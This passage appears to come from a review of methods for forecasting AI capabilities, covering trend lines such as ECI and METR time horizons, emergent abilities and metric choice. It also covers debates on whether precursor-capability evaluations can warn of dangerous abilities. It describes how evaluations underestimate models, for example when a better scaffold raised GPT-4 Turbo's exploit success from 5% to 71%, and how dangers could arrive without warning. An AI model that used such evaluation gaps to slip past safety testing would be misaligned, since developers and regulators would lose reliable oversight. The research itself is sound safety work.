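These rankings rest on few data points, since only a handful of models are at the frontier at any time. Some of the test windows were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about how the methods perform over longer periods. An error of 8 points is respectable, but policymakers cannot infer from it what error to expect two years ahead.

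### From a date to a score

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three harder tests of agents. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Cybench consists of security exercises, and RE-Bench covers machine-learning research engineering. They predicted Elo from date and then score from Elo, because nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating, whereas many lack the test scores needed to calculate the first component.

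Their paper lists the release dates, ratings and scores, so anyone can redo the SWE-Bench forecast for January 2026. Seven of the listed models had the highest rating in the table when they came out, from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 (1106) to o1 in December 2024 (1335). The best straight line through them is:

R = 1247 + 77t

R is the rating and t is the number of years since the start of 2024. At the start of 2026, t is 2 and the predicted rating is 1401. The next step uses all 14 models that have both a rating and a SWE-Bench score, whether or not they were at the frontier. The S-shaped curve that fits them best is:

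score = 1/(1 + e^(−0.0131(R − 1388)))

With R = 1401, the exponent is −0.170 and e^−0.170 is 0.844. The predicted score is 1/1.844, or 54%, which matches the published forecast.

The best model in the table, o1, had scored 34%, so the forecast relies on a part of the curve with no data. That part is also the steepest. A rating 20 points lower would give a forecast of 48%, and one 20 points higher would give 61%.

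The 54% forecast is for models running in a simple *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work in steps. A better scaffold can matter as much as a better model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one that Pimpale and colleagues knew of. Their second forecast, which included the best published results, was 87%. For Cybench, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%.

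They also estimated that models would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench in December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a government to plan much around.

### Why release date can do better than compute

Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date works as a forecasting input because, over time, the compute behind frontier models has grown and the methods have improved. A curve fitted to compute accounts only for the growth in compute.

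In their data, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, released in July 2023, scored 24% on MMLU-PRO. Qwen1.5 with 32 billion parameters came out about seven months later and scored 45%, despite using roughly 30% less training compute. A curve relating compute to score would have predicted a lower score for the newer model, while a trend over time would at least have predicted a rise.

Pimpale and colleagues make the same criticism of forecasts based on one family's compute. Ruan and colleagues' formula can predict the performance of a larger Llama 2 model from smaller ones, but the next frontier model will probably come from a new family with a better training recipe. Pimpale and colleagues expect a family-specific forecast to be too low because it misses advances made between families.

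Using the date avoids this problem only while methods keep improving at about the usual rate. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their predictions to models that had improved mainly through more and better pretraining. In February 2025, a few months after OpenAI released o1, they warned that it might be the start of a different paradigm, in which progress could be faster than they had forecast.

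### Two trend lines

The best-known trend lines today are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

Individual tests go out of date quickly, because new models soon get nearly everything right. The ECI joins many tests into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method estimates all these numbers together from the available scores. The original study used 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. The research organisation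 Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so the method did not force the straight-line rise in capability over time that the original study found.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take between a second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran each model about eight times on every task, and fitted this curve:

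p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

Forecasters can extend the trend in either measure to predict later models. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, where GPT-5 stood at 2.65, and projected about 4.4 for October 2028. Forecasters can convert such a value into an expected score on any benchmark already on the scale by using that benchmark's S-shaped curve, as Epoch AI does in a public chart. Kwa and colleagues asked when models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Their central estimate was mid-2029,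 but about two years sooner if the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued. The date therefore depends heavily on a small set of recent models. The trend can also continue beyond what the tasks can measure. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that the task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### The argument that a trend already includes new inventions

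People often worry that a new invention will break these trends, and those who trust the trends reply that they have already continued through several. Between GPT-2 and o3, developers found a better balance between model size and data, trained models on human feedback, taught them to use tools and added large-scale reinforcement learning. The time horizon kept growing exponentially throughout. Kwa and colleagues also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. People who trust the trends conclude that a forecaster doesn't need to know what the next invention will be, because the slope already reflects the usual rate of invention.

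Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the slope comes from better methods. They used three generations of Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms and data. In their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. Without any growth in compute, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the observed 0.55. The 0.3 figure is very uncertain, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, but even 0.1 is a substantial contribution, and a forecast that assumes a fixed recipe would leave it out.

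Forecasters' track records also give this view some support. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people predicted AI capabilities well simply by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo adds that the method fails for politics and culture, where the same people did much worse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

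The argument works best when there are many inventions and most are modest, like most of the single changes Gundlach and colleagues measured. A large invention can change the slope of the trend line. Ho and colleagues report that a line drawn in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have been slightly too low over the next year. They also point out that the line doesn't account for what drives it. A slowdown in compute could flatten it, and AI systems that do AI research could make it steeper.

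The trend line also describes general ability, but developers prioritise different skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at fixing software than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than theirs implied on a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. If a developer trained a model hard for cyberattack or biology, the model could likewise be well ahead of the general trend in that field.

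### The vertical scale is a choice

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. A steady trend means that capability rises by equal amounts in equal times, but nobody has established what counts as an equal amount. Test scores show which of two models is better, but they show by how much only on a scale that somebody has chosen.

In the ECI, this choice follows from the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with an average slope, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Lewis argues that curves of other shapes can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently, though he grants that this would change the details more than the overall picture. He sees a bigger problem in that the method assumes the same shape for every benchmark, while people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If newer tests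 separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress could look like an acceleration. Epoch AI is more confident in the scale and describes it as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

The time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes people. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) sees human time as a common measure for very different tasks, and thinks the clear trend suggests that it measures something real. But Ord notes that some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, while others are slow for people and easy for AI, so human time can't fully explain how hard a task is for AI.

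Lewis points out that the horizon grows roughly exponentially with the share of METR's tasks a model completes, doubling about every six percentage points. The same results therefore look like steady progress when measured by the share of tasks completed and exponential growth when measured by the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks a better explanation may be that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty.

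A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so the forecast from extending a straight line depends on the scale. Forecasters can at least choose a scale on which past progress has been regular. METR did this when it compared fits and found that exponential growth matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. But a few years of noisy data cannot rule out every alternative, and the alternatives diverge most in the years being forecast.

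A forecaster who follows only an overall index can miss differences between kinds of ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits benchmark results with four kinds of ability instead of one, and compares models with groups of people on each. Models had already passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On agentic tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. Human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence, but extending the trend in a straight line put models ahead of the top groups in 2027 and 2028.

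## The view that neither kind of forecast can carry a safety decision

To judge whether a planned model is safe to train, a developer needs both a forecast of its exam scores and grounds for believing that no dangerous ability will appear during training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, November 2024) argues that developers cannot currently supply those grounds. Barnett and Thiergart, who are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extended the argument a month later in their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do.

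### Testing for precursors

The plan they criticise relies on *precursor capabilities*, which are easier abilities that evaluators expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Evaluators list the ways a future model could cause harm, choose a precursor for each, and design test tasks for the precursors. They then try to get the current model to do those tasks. If it succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions in place. If it fails, the developer assumes that some amount of further scaling, called the *safety buffer*, is safe, and tests again before scaling that far. Several companies' safety policies depend on such a buffer.

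This is also a forecast, because the evaluators infer from a failure today that the danger is still some time away, although they don't need a fitted curve to do so.

Barnett and Thiergart describe three possible outcomes of testing for a precursor to a dangerous ability. In the intended case, a test detects the precursor and the developer has time to act. In another, the gap between precursor and danger is smaller than expected, so a model goes from harmless to dangerous between two scheduled tests. More frequent testing would fix that. In the worst case, the dangerous ability arrives without the precursor or at the same moment, so there is no warning period. This could happen if a single underlying change produced both.

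Reliability at each step can drive both abilities. Suppose a precursor test takes ten steps, a real attack takes twenty, and the model has to get every step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time passes the test 3% of the time and almost never completes the attack. At 95% per step, it passes the test 60% of the time and completes the attack 36% of the time. If those were two successive models, the developer would have gone from an apparently safe model to a dangerous one. An intermediate model, at 85%, would have passed the test 20% of the time and completed the attack only 4% of the time, so testing it would have given some warning, but if reliability jumped, there would be no intermediate model to test.

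### The seven assumptions

The plan works only if seven assumptions about future models hold. The table gives Barnett and Thiergart's judgement of each, and adds whether the assumption could fail even if the developer changes only the scale and not the recipe.

| Assumption | Can developers justify it? | Could it fail with the same recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps eventually for misuse; not for models acting on their own | Yes, through an oversight |
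| The test tasks measure the precursor well | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for models acting on their own | Yes, if the model has another way to do the task |
| The dangerous ability requires the precursor | Plausible in some cases, but not rigorously at present | Yes, though smaller models give evidence about the usual order |
| Evaluators bring out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for models acting on their own | Yes, if someone finds better tools or prompts |
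| The compute gap is large enough | No, because nobody can predict its size or whether it exists | Yes, if the gap is small or the tests are far apart |
| Evaluators track everything that raises capability | Possibly, if developers report honestly | Only through changes after training, such as better tools |
| The forecasts are accurate enough | Not yet, for lack of a track record | Yes, if one ability departs from the general trend |

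The assumption that tests show a model's full ability has already failed in practice. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, without retraining it, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who saw only the 5% result would have judged the model much further from dangerous capability than it was.

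**The precursor has to be necessary.** Every possible route to the dangerous ability must pass through it, and nobody has a good method for showing that one ability must come before another. The trend view offers some support, because if most differences between models come down to general ability, models should usually master easier tasks first, but this holds only on average. A language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts miss, without first passing the tests those experts would set. A model can also pick up skills from its prompt without further training, so one that narrowly fails each component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while doing the task.

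**The compute gap has to be large enough.** Better algorithms and later training stages can take a model from a precursor ability to the dangerous one while compute stays the same. How fast this happens is disputed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) starts from an older estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. Counting later training stages too, and using models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates that the compute needed falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous ability needs ten times the compute of its precursor, a developer that never increased its compute would cross the gap in about 25 months at the threefold rate, 10 months at 16-fold, and less than 7 months at 60-fold.

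The higher figures may be overestimates. According to a reply to the estimate on the forum LessWrong, they depend mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and excluding those models would probably give a result close to the older one. But even at the threefold rate, a buffer measured in raw operations shrinks every month. A developer has to measure it in effective compute, which requires knowing how much more efficient its new recipe is.

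**Evaluators have to track every input**, including architecture, data quality and the training setup as well as compute. Barnett and Thiergart are most optimistic here, since developers know what they have changed and a law could require them to report it. But a complete list of changes doesn't show how much each one adds. Gundlach and colleagues ran small-scale experiments on the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 and could account for less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold. If researchers have this much trouble attributing past gains, an auditor will struggle to estimate the effect of a new architecture from a developer's description.

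**The forecasts have to be accurate.** Barnett and Thiergart accept that a good track record would justify some confidence, but they found no such record in 2024 and doubted that enough generations of models would appear to build one before the danger arrived. Their doubt is reasonable, because even if ten generations in a row passed without a missed warning, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that the generations are alike, which would no longer hold under a new training method. The successful forecasts for GPT-4 and those from the observational scaling laws concerned ordinary tests such as programming exercises, so they add little to a record on dangerous abilities.

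### How much of this depends on a change of paradigm

Most of the argument applies even if training methods stay the same, since evaluators can still overlook a route to harm, choose a poor test or fail to elicit a capability. Only the part about tracking inputs depends on a change in methods, because tracking them is nearly trivial when only scale changes.

The evidence that a precursor comes first, that the gap is wide and that the forecasts are accurate all comes from models trained with the old methods, so a new paradigm could make all of it out of date at once. A developer who has checked each point carefully might mistake them for independent safeguards.

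The argument's weak point is its standard of proof. Barnett and Thiergart show that nobody can rigorously justify the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are usually false. They do not estimate how often precursor tests would miss a danger, and a test that caught nine dangers in ten would be worth running. They agree that developers should keep testing, but object to treating a passed test as proof of safety. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to independent experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. In the December paper they also call for conservative red lines and outside audits, but concede that they cannot adequately say what would make AI systems safe. Someone who thinks that stopping has serious drawbacks, or that other developers would carry on regardless, could accept all their premises and still rely on imperfect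 forecasts.

### The claim that the dangerous systems will come from elsewhere

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in nearly every field. He thinks a different kind of learning algorithm will, and that today's curves relating compute to performance are "just irrelevant" to it. As a precedent, he cites the different scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers, and he expects the next algorithm to differ from transformers much more than transformers differ from LSTMs.

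Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. The human genome is small, so whatever it specifies must be fairly simple. Yet one brain design, without modification, produced farming, science and space rockets. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that developers are making up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

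He makes two estimates that matter for forecasting. One is that the new kind of AI could reach human level with a thousand times less training compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2×10^25 operations, so such a model would need around 2×10^22, only twice as much as the largest pilot run Meta used to forecast Llama 3. Monitoring only the biggest training runs would therefore miss it.

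Byrnes's other estimate is that once the new approach can do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. He expects that to take at most about two calendar years, and doesn't rule out a single training run that crosses both thresholds within a week. He expects such a short gap because the new systems would learn differently from language models. A language model absorbs human knowledge by imitating text, so it becomes useful early and then improves slowly. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from scratch by playing against itself. Such a system is unimpressive for a long time because it has to work everything out, but there is no reason for its progress to stop once it matches people.

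If Byrnes is right, both forecasting methods fail. The trend across released models is measured on the wrong kind of system, and small runs of the new algorithm look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Precursor tests are also unreliable because he expects these systems to keep learning after training, so one might fail a test and later work out how to do the task.

Several replies to the essay question whether progress would be abrupt more than whether a new algorithm would arrive. A long comment argues that a weaker version of any new method will appear first, that developers will combine it with language models, and that it will become practical on very large clusters well before anyone can run it on a gaming computer. The comment also questions the AlphaZero analogy. It uses the published training curve of a related Go program to estimate that going from a skilled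 amateur to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute. A gap that large would leave room for several tests if someone was running them.

Another commenter notes that several newer architectures, including Mamba and xLSTM, match the transformer without clearly beating it, and takes this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Someone else replies that these designs may all have the same limit because they take the same general approach. Nobody has yet built a design that takes a different approach, so the evidence fits both views.

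Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that the trend lines will hold even if language models stall. It argues that large developers have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works. Once scaling stops working, they will try the alternatives already available to them, and progress will resume from about where it left off, at about the same rate. On this view, a forecaster can extend the current trend without knowing which paradigm will continue it.

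The same essay supports the sceptics with an estimate based on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *t*/(*a* + *t*) of ending within the next *t* years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. The rule is crude, but if it's even roughly right, a safety plan for the next few years has to allow for a new paradigm. Whether that is alarming depends on whether the new paradigm will start where the old one stopped. The essay argues that developers' incentives make this likely, but those incentives would not apply to a small group working on something the large developers had ignored.

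Byrnes still holds his view. In a July 2026 addition to the 2025 essay, he argues that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on data and compute, so the same pattern would not apply to brain-like AI. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, adds that reinforcement learning has not changed how language models mainly learn. He estimates that even if it took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns, although he grants that this small part makes a large practical difference. In a comment there, he still holds that people can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way language models never will, but he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions.

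By 2026 language models were producing new results in mathematics, though Byrnes had written in 2025 that he expected them to remain a research aid in the same category as a search engine. In another comment he discusses these results, with the unit distance conjecture as his main example, and argues that mathematicians with the right background can quickly follow such solutions using concepts they already have. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which went past centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. The results still suggest that he underrated language models as researchers. They don't settle whether a much more efficient algorithm exists, and if one does, language models that can do research may help people find it sooner.

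### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest defence of planning around present methods. In it, Google DeepMind states the assumptions behind its safety research, including that the current paradigm will continue and that progress will be approximately continuous.

Their reasons for expecting the paradigm to continue are mostly economic. Scaling has a strong record, and they find it plausible that compute, data and algorithms will keep improving at recent rates until 2030. They cite an analysis in which a training run of 2×10^29 operations is feasible by then, ten million times Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like system. Developers have spent heavily on hardware for present methods, a large workforce has trained in them, and no rival is close to competitive. They acknowledge that rising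 costs are also a reason to expect change, because a cheaper alternative becomes more valuable as scaling gets more expensive.

However, they define the paradigm broadly, as the use of growing compute and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. A new architecture or large-scale reinforcement learning would fit this definition. Their examples of a real departure are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains. So the paradigm could continue in their sense even if every fitted curve in use today stopped working. They acknowledge that a radically different training technique could stay within the paradigm, follow its own scaling law and be a discontinuous improvement, though they consider this unlikely.

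The case therefore rests mainly on *approximate continuity*, which Shah and colleagues use to mean that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as compute, data and research effort increase. They do not claim that capabilities rise smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, progress could become extremely fast and still count as continuous, because research effort would have risen just as quickly.

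They first cite the history of technology. When thousands of people work to improve something, progress comes from solving many separate problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. A historical search found only a few jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Evidence from AI also supports their view, though not conclusively. Broad test averages are predictable across a tenfold increase in compute, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points. On single tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% in one step, and those steps increased compute roughly tenfold or more.

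Their assumption allows for some surprising jumps in capability, provided that the model doesn't go straight from incapable to reliable, that jumps are rare enough for the developer to deal with each one, and that each affects only a narrow skill. Reliability matters because severe harm usually requires carrying out a complicated plan. In the twenty-step attack above, even a model that completed each step 95% of the time failed nearly two times in three. But unreliability offers less protection when a failed attempt has few consequences and the model can try again. With three independent attempts, the same model would succeed at least once about 74% of the time.

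They also describe a jump in capabilities that no developer could schedule a test for. Someone outside the company might discover a way of prompting or equipping a released model that greatly increases its abilities. Users everywhere would then have capabilities that no one had tested for safety.

Shah and colleagues describe what would follow if they were wrong. If scaling stopped improving models, much of their research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. If jumps in capability became common, developers would need wider and wider safety margins, until adequate protection was no longer practical. Barnett and Thiergart largely agree with Shah and colleagues about these consequences, but the two groups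 disagree about how likely a break is and who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime.

### What would change each side's mind

Barnett and Thiergart limit their December argument to evaluations that judge a model by its observed behaviour. A reliable way to read a model's abilities from its internal workings would therefore answer much of the argument, as would a tested theory of which abilities must precede others. Without either, they would need to see correct forecasts of dangerous abilities over several generations of models to be persuaded, including at least one generation in which the training method changed.

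Byrnes proposes testing whether language models can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. If they did, his claim that they are the wrong kind of algorithm would be hard to maintain. His claim about abruptness would be weaker if a brain-like system became commercially useful and then improved gradually for years. Neither observation is available early, and a theory that makes few near-term predictions is hard to correct in time.

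For Google DeepMind, the clearest counterevidence would be a jump from near-chance to reliable performance across many unrelated tasks after only a modest increase in inputs. To recognise such a jump, a developer would have to record its compute, data and research effort beforehand, including work done by AI systems. Otherwise anyone could explain the jump away by claiming that research effort had risen. Faster progress alone would not be counterevidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. This acceleration is a problem for forecasts that extend a straight line through release dates, but it is compatible with smooth progress relative to inputs.

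The claim that a new paradigm would continue the old trend needs a different test. Forecasters would have to fix their trend line before a new method arrives, then check where its first strong models fall. Another ordinary release that lands on the line cannot show whether the claim is true, because it comes from the old paradigm.

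## Whether task scores are predictable when the recipe stays the same

A forecast can fail even when a developer keeps the same training recipe. The developer might correctly predict its next model's loss, but it still has to turn that loss into a score on a particular test, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how reliably anyone can do this.

### Abilities that appeared only in large models

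The disagreement over whether task scores are predictable began with graphs on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones suddenly did well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. It defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

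For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2×10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly only at about 10^23, so a threshold estimated from GPT-3 would have been about five times too low for LaMDA. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while the largest GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models, trained with 3×10^23 to 5×10^23, did much better.

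The largest GPT-3 model also did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much compute, so the obstacle was scale rather than the recipe.

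Some training methods changed from harmful to helpful as models grew. Instruction tuning made models worse if they had been trained with 7×10^21 operations or fewer, and better at 10^23. A developer who tried it only on small models would have rejected it. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so the scale at which it starts to help also depends on the recipe.

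*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a list of 137 emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues also pointed to dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did not beat chance, and considered them prime candidates for the next jumps in performance.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

A test that gives credit only for exact answers can hide gradual progress. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored near chance. They thought this kind of scoring explained the jumps in scores only partly at best, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose from a few options. The improving loss also didn't show when the score would start to rise.

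In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric was the main cause. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has n tokens that must all be right, then approximately:

accuracy = p^n

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a 20-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, accuracy is p^20. At p = 0.70, accuracy is below 0.001, so a test with a hundred questions would probably record a score of zero. Accuracy is still only about 0.01 at p = 0.80, then rises to 0.12 at p = 0.90 and 0.82 at p = 0.99. Over the same four values of p, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0.2. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but it produces curves much like the published jumps.

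The formula also suggests a way to forecast accuracy. The loss on a token is −log p, so −log(accuracy) is about n times the loss. If the loss on the answer falls as a power law, −log(accuracy) does too. OpenAI used a power law of this form to forecast GPT-4's coding score.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice was correct. The researchers also made smoothly improving image models appear to jump in ability by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only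 if the error fell below a cutoff.

An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented this as a reason to worry less about unpredictable abilities in larger models. In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported abilities are mirages, and they explicitly allow that language models may have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

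One objection is that people often care about the metric that jumps. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, argue that a smoother measure does not explain a sudden rise in exact matches. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, add that policy-relevant measures may inherently have thresholds. For example, an attack program with one wrong token in 20 may not run at all.

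Some jumps also remain when researchers use smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two exam collections, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Both measures started to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues, too, found a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, using a probability-based measure.

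Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models on addition with different random seeds, which set the random elements of a training run. The models' results on longer numbers fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. Near the threshold for an ability, a developer could therefore repeat the same recipe and get a different outcome, so the best possible forecast would be a probability.

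*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes whether these abilities appear suddenly as contested. But both sides have found small models improving at a task before the improvement appears in their scores. To use that in a forecast, forecasters have to know which hidden quantity to measure and how to convert it into the score.

### Why loss and test scores come apart

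Converting loss into a score is especially difficult for multiple-choice tests, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so the score also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct option 0.4 on a question with four options. The answer is right if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. The loss on the correct option is 0.92 in both cases.

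"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" examined how closely models' results on individual questions followed training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that those of the available options added up to one reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

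The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 paper's recommendation to use smooth measures, including the Brier score, for forecasting, since a smooth measure can remove an apparent jump and still be hard to predict.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so the effects do not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. These probabilities tend to rise with compute, as does the correct option's, but they can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the correct option.

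The two-step forecasts by Meta and by Bhagia and colleagues have this weakness, because their task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer. They can still work if, as models grow, the probabilities of right and wrong answers keep roughly the same relationship. This is more likely within one model family.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out how often scores do follow loss in a simple way. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and plotted scores against loss. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

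- *inverse*: scores get worse as models improve
- *nonmonotonic*: scores change direction
- *noisy*: scores improve, but very unevenly
- *trendless*: scores show no clear direction
- *breakthrough*: scores stay flat and then rise steeply

They then compared ten of the tasks with results from another project, by Magnusson and colleagues, and found that three behaved differently. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in the first project but followed a clean scaling law in the second, even when both used the same training text. The projects differed in details such as model architecture, question format, and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

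The text used to measure loss can also change which training data looks better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, and worse when they measured it on computer code. Two teams could therefore study the same models and disagree about which training data to scale up.

Lourie and colleagues judged whether scores followed a simple law, not how far forecasts missed, so the 39% figure does not mean that 61% of forecasts fail. An S-shaped curve could describe some of the breakthrough tasks, but someone with results only from the flat part of such a curve cannot tell when it will rise. As Schaeffer and colleagues noted in their 2025 study of mathematics problems, none of the 46 tasks required the model to generate its own answer, which is an important kind of test. Lourie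 and colleagues allow that better techniques for measuring and estimating scaling laws might overcome these difficulties. Researchers have proposed several, some before Lourie and colleagues' study.

### Detecting an ability before it shows in the scores

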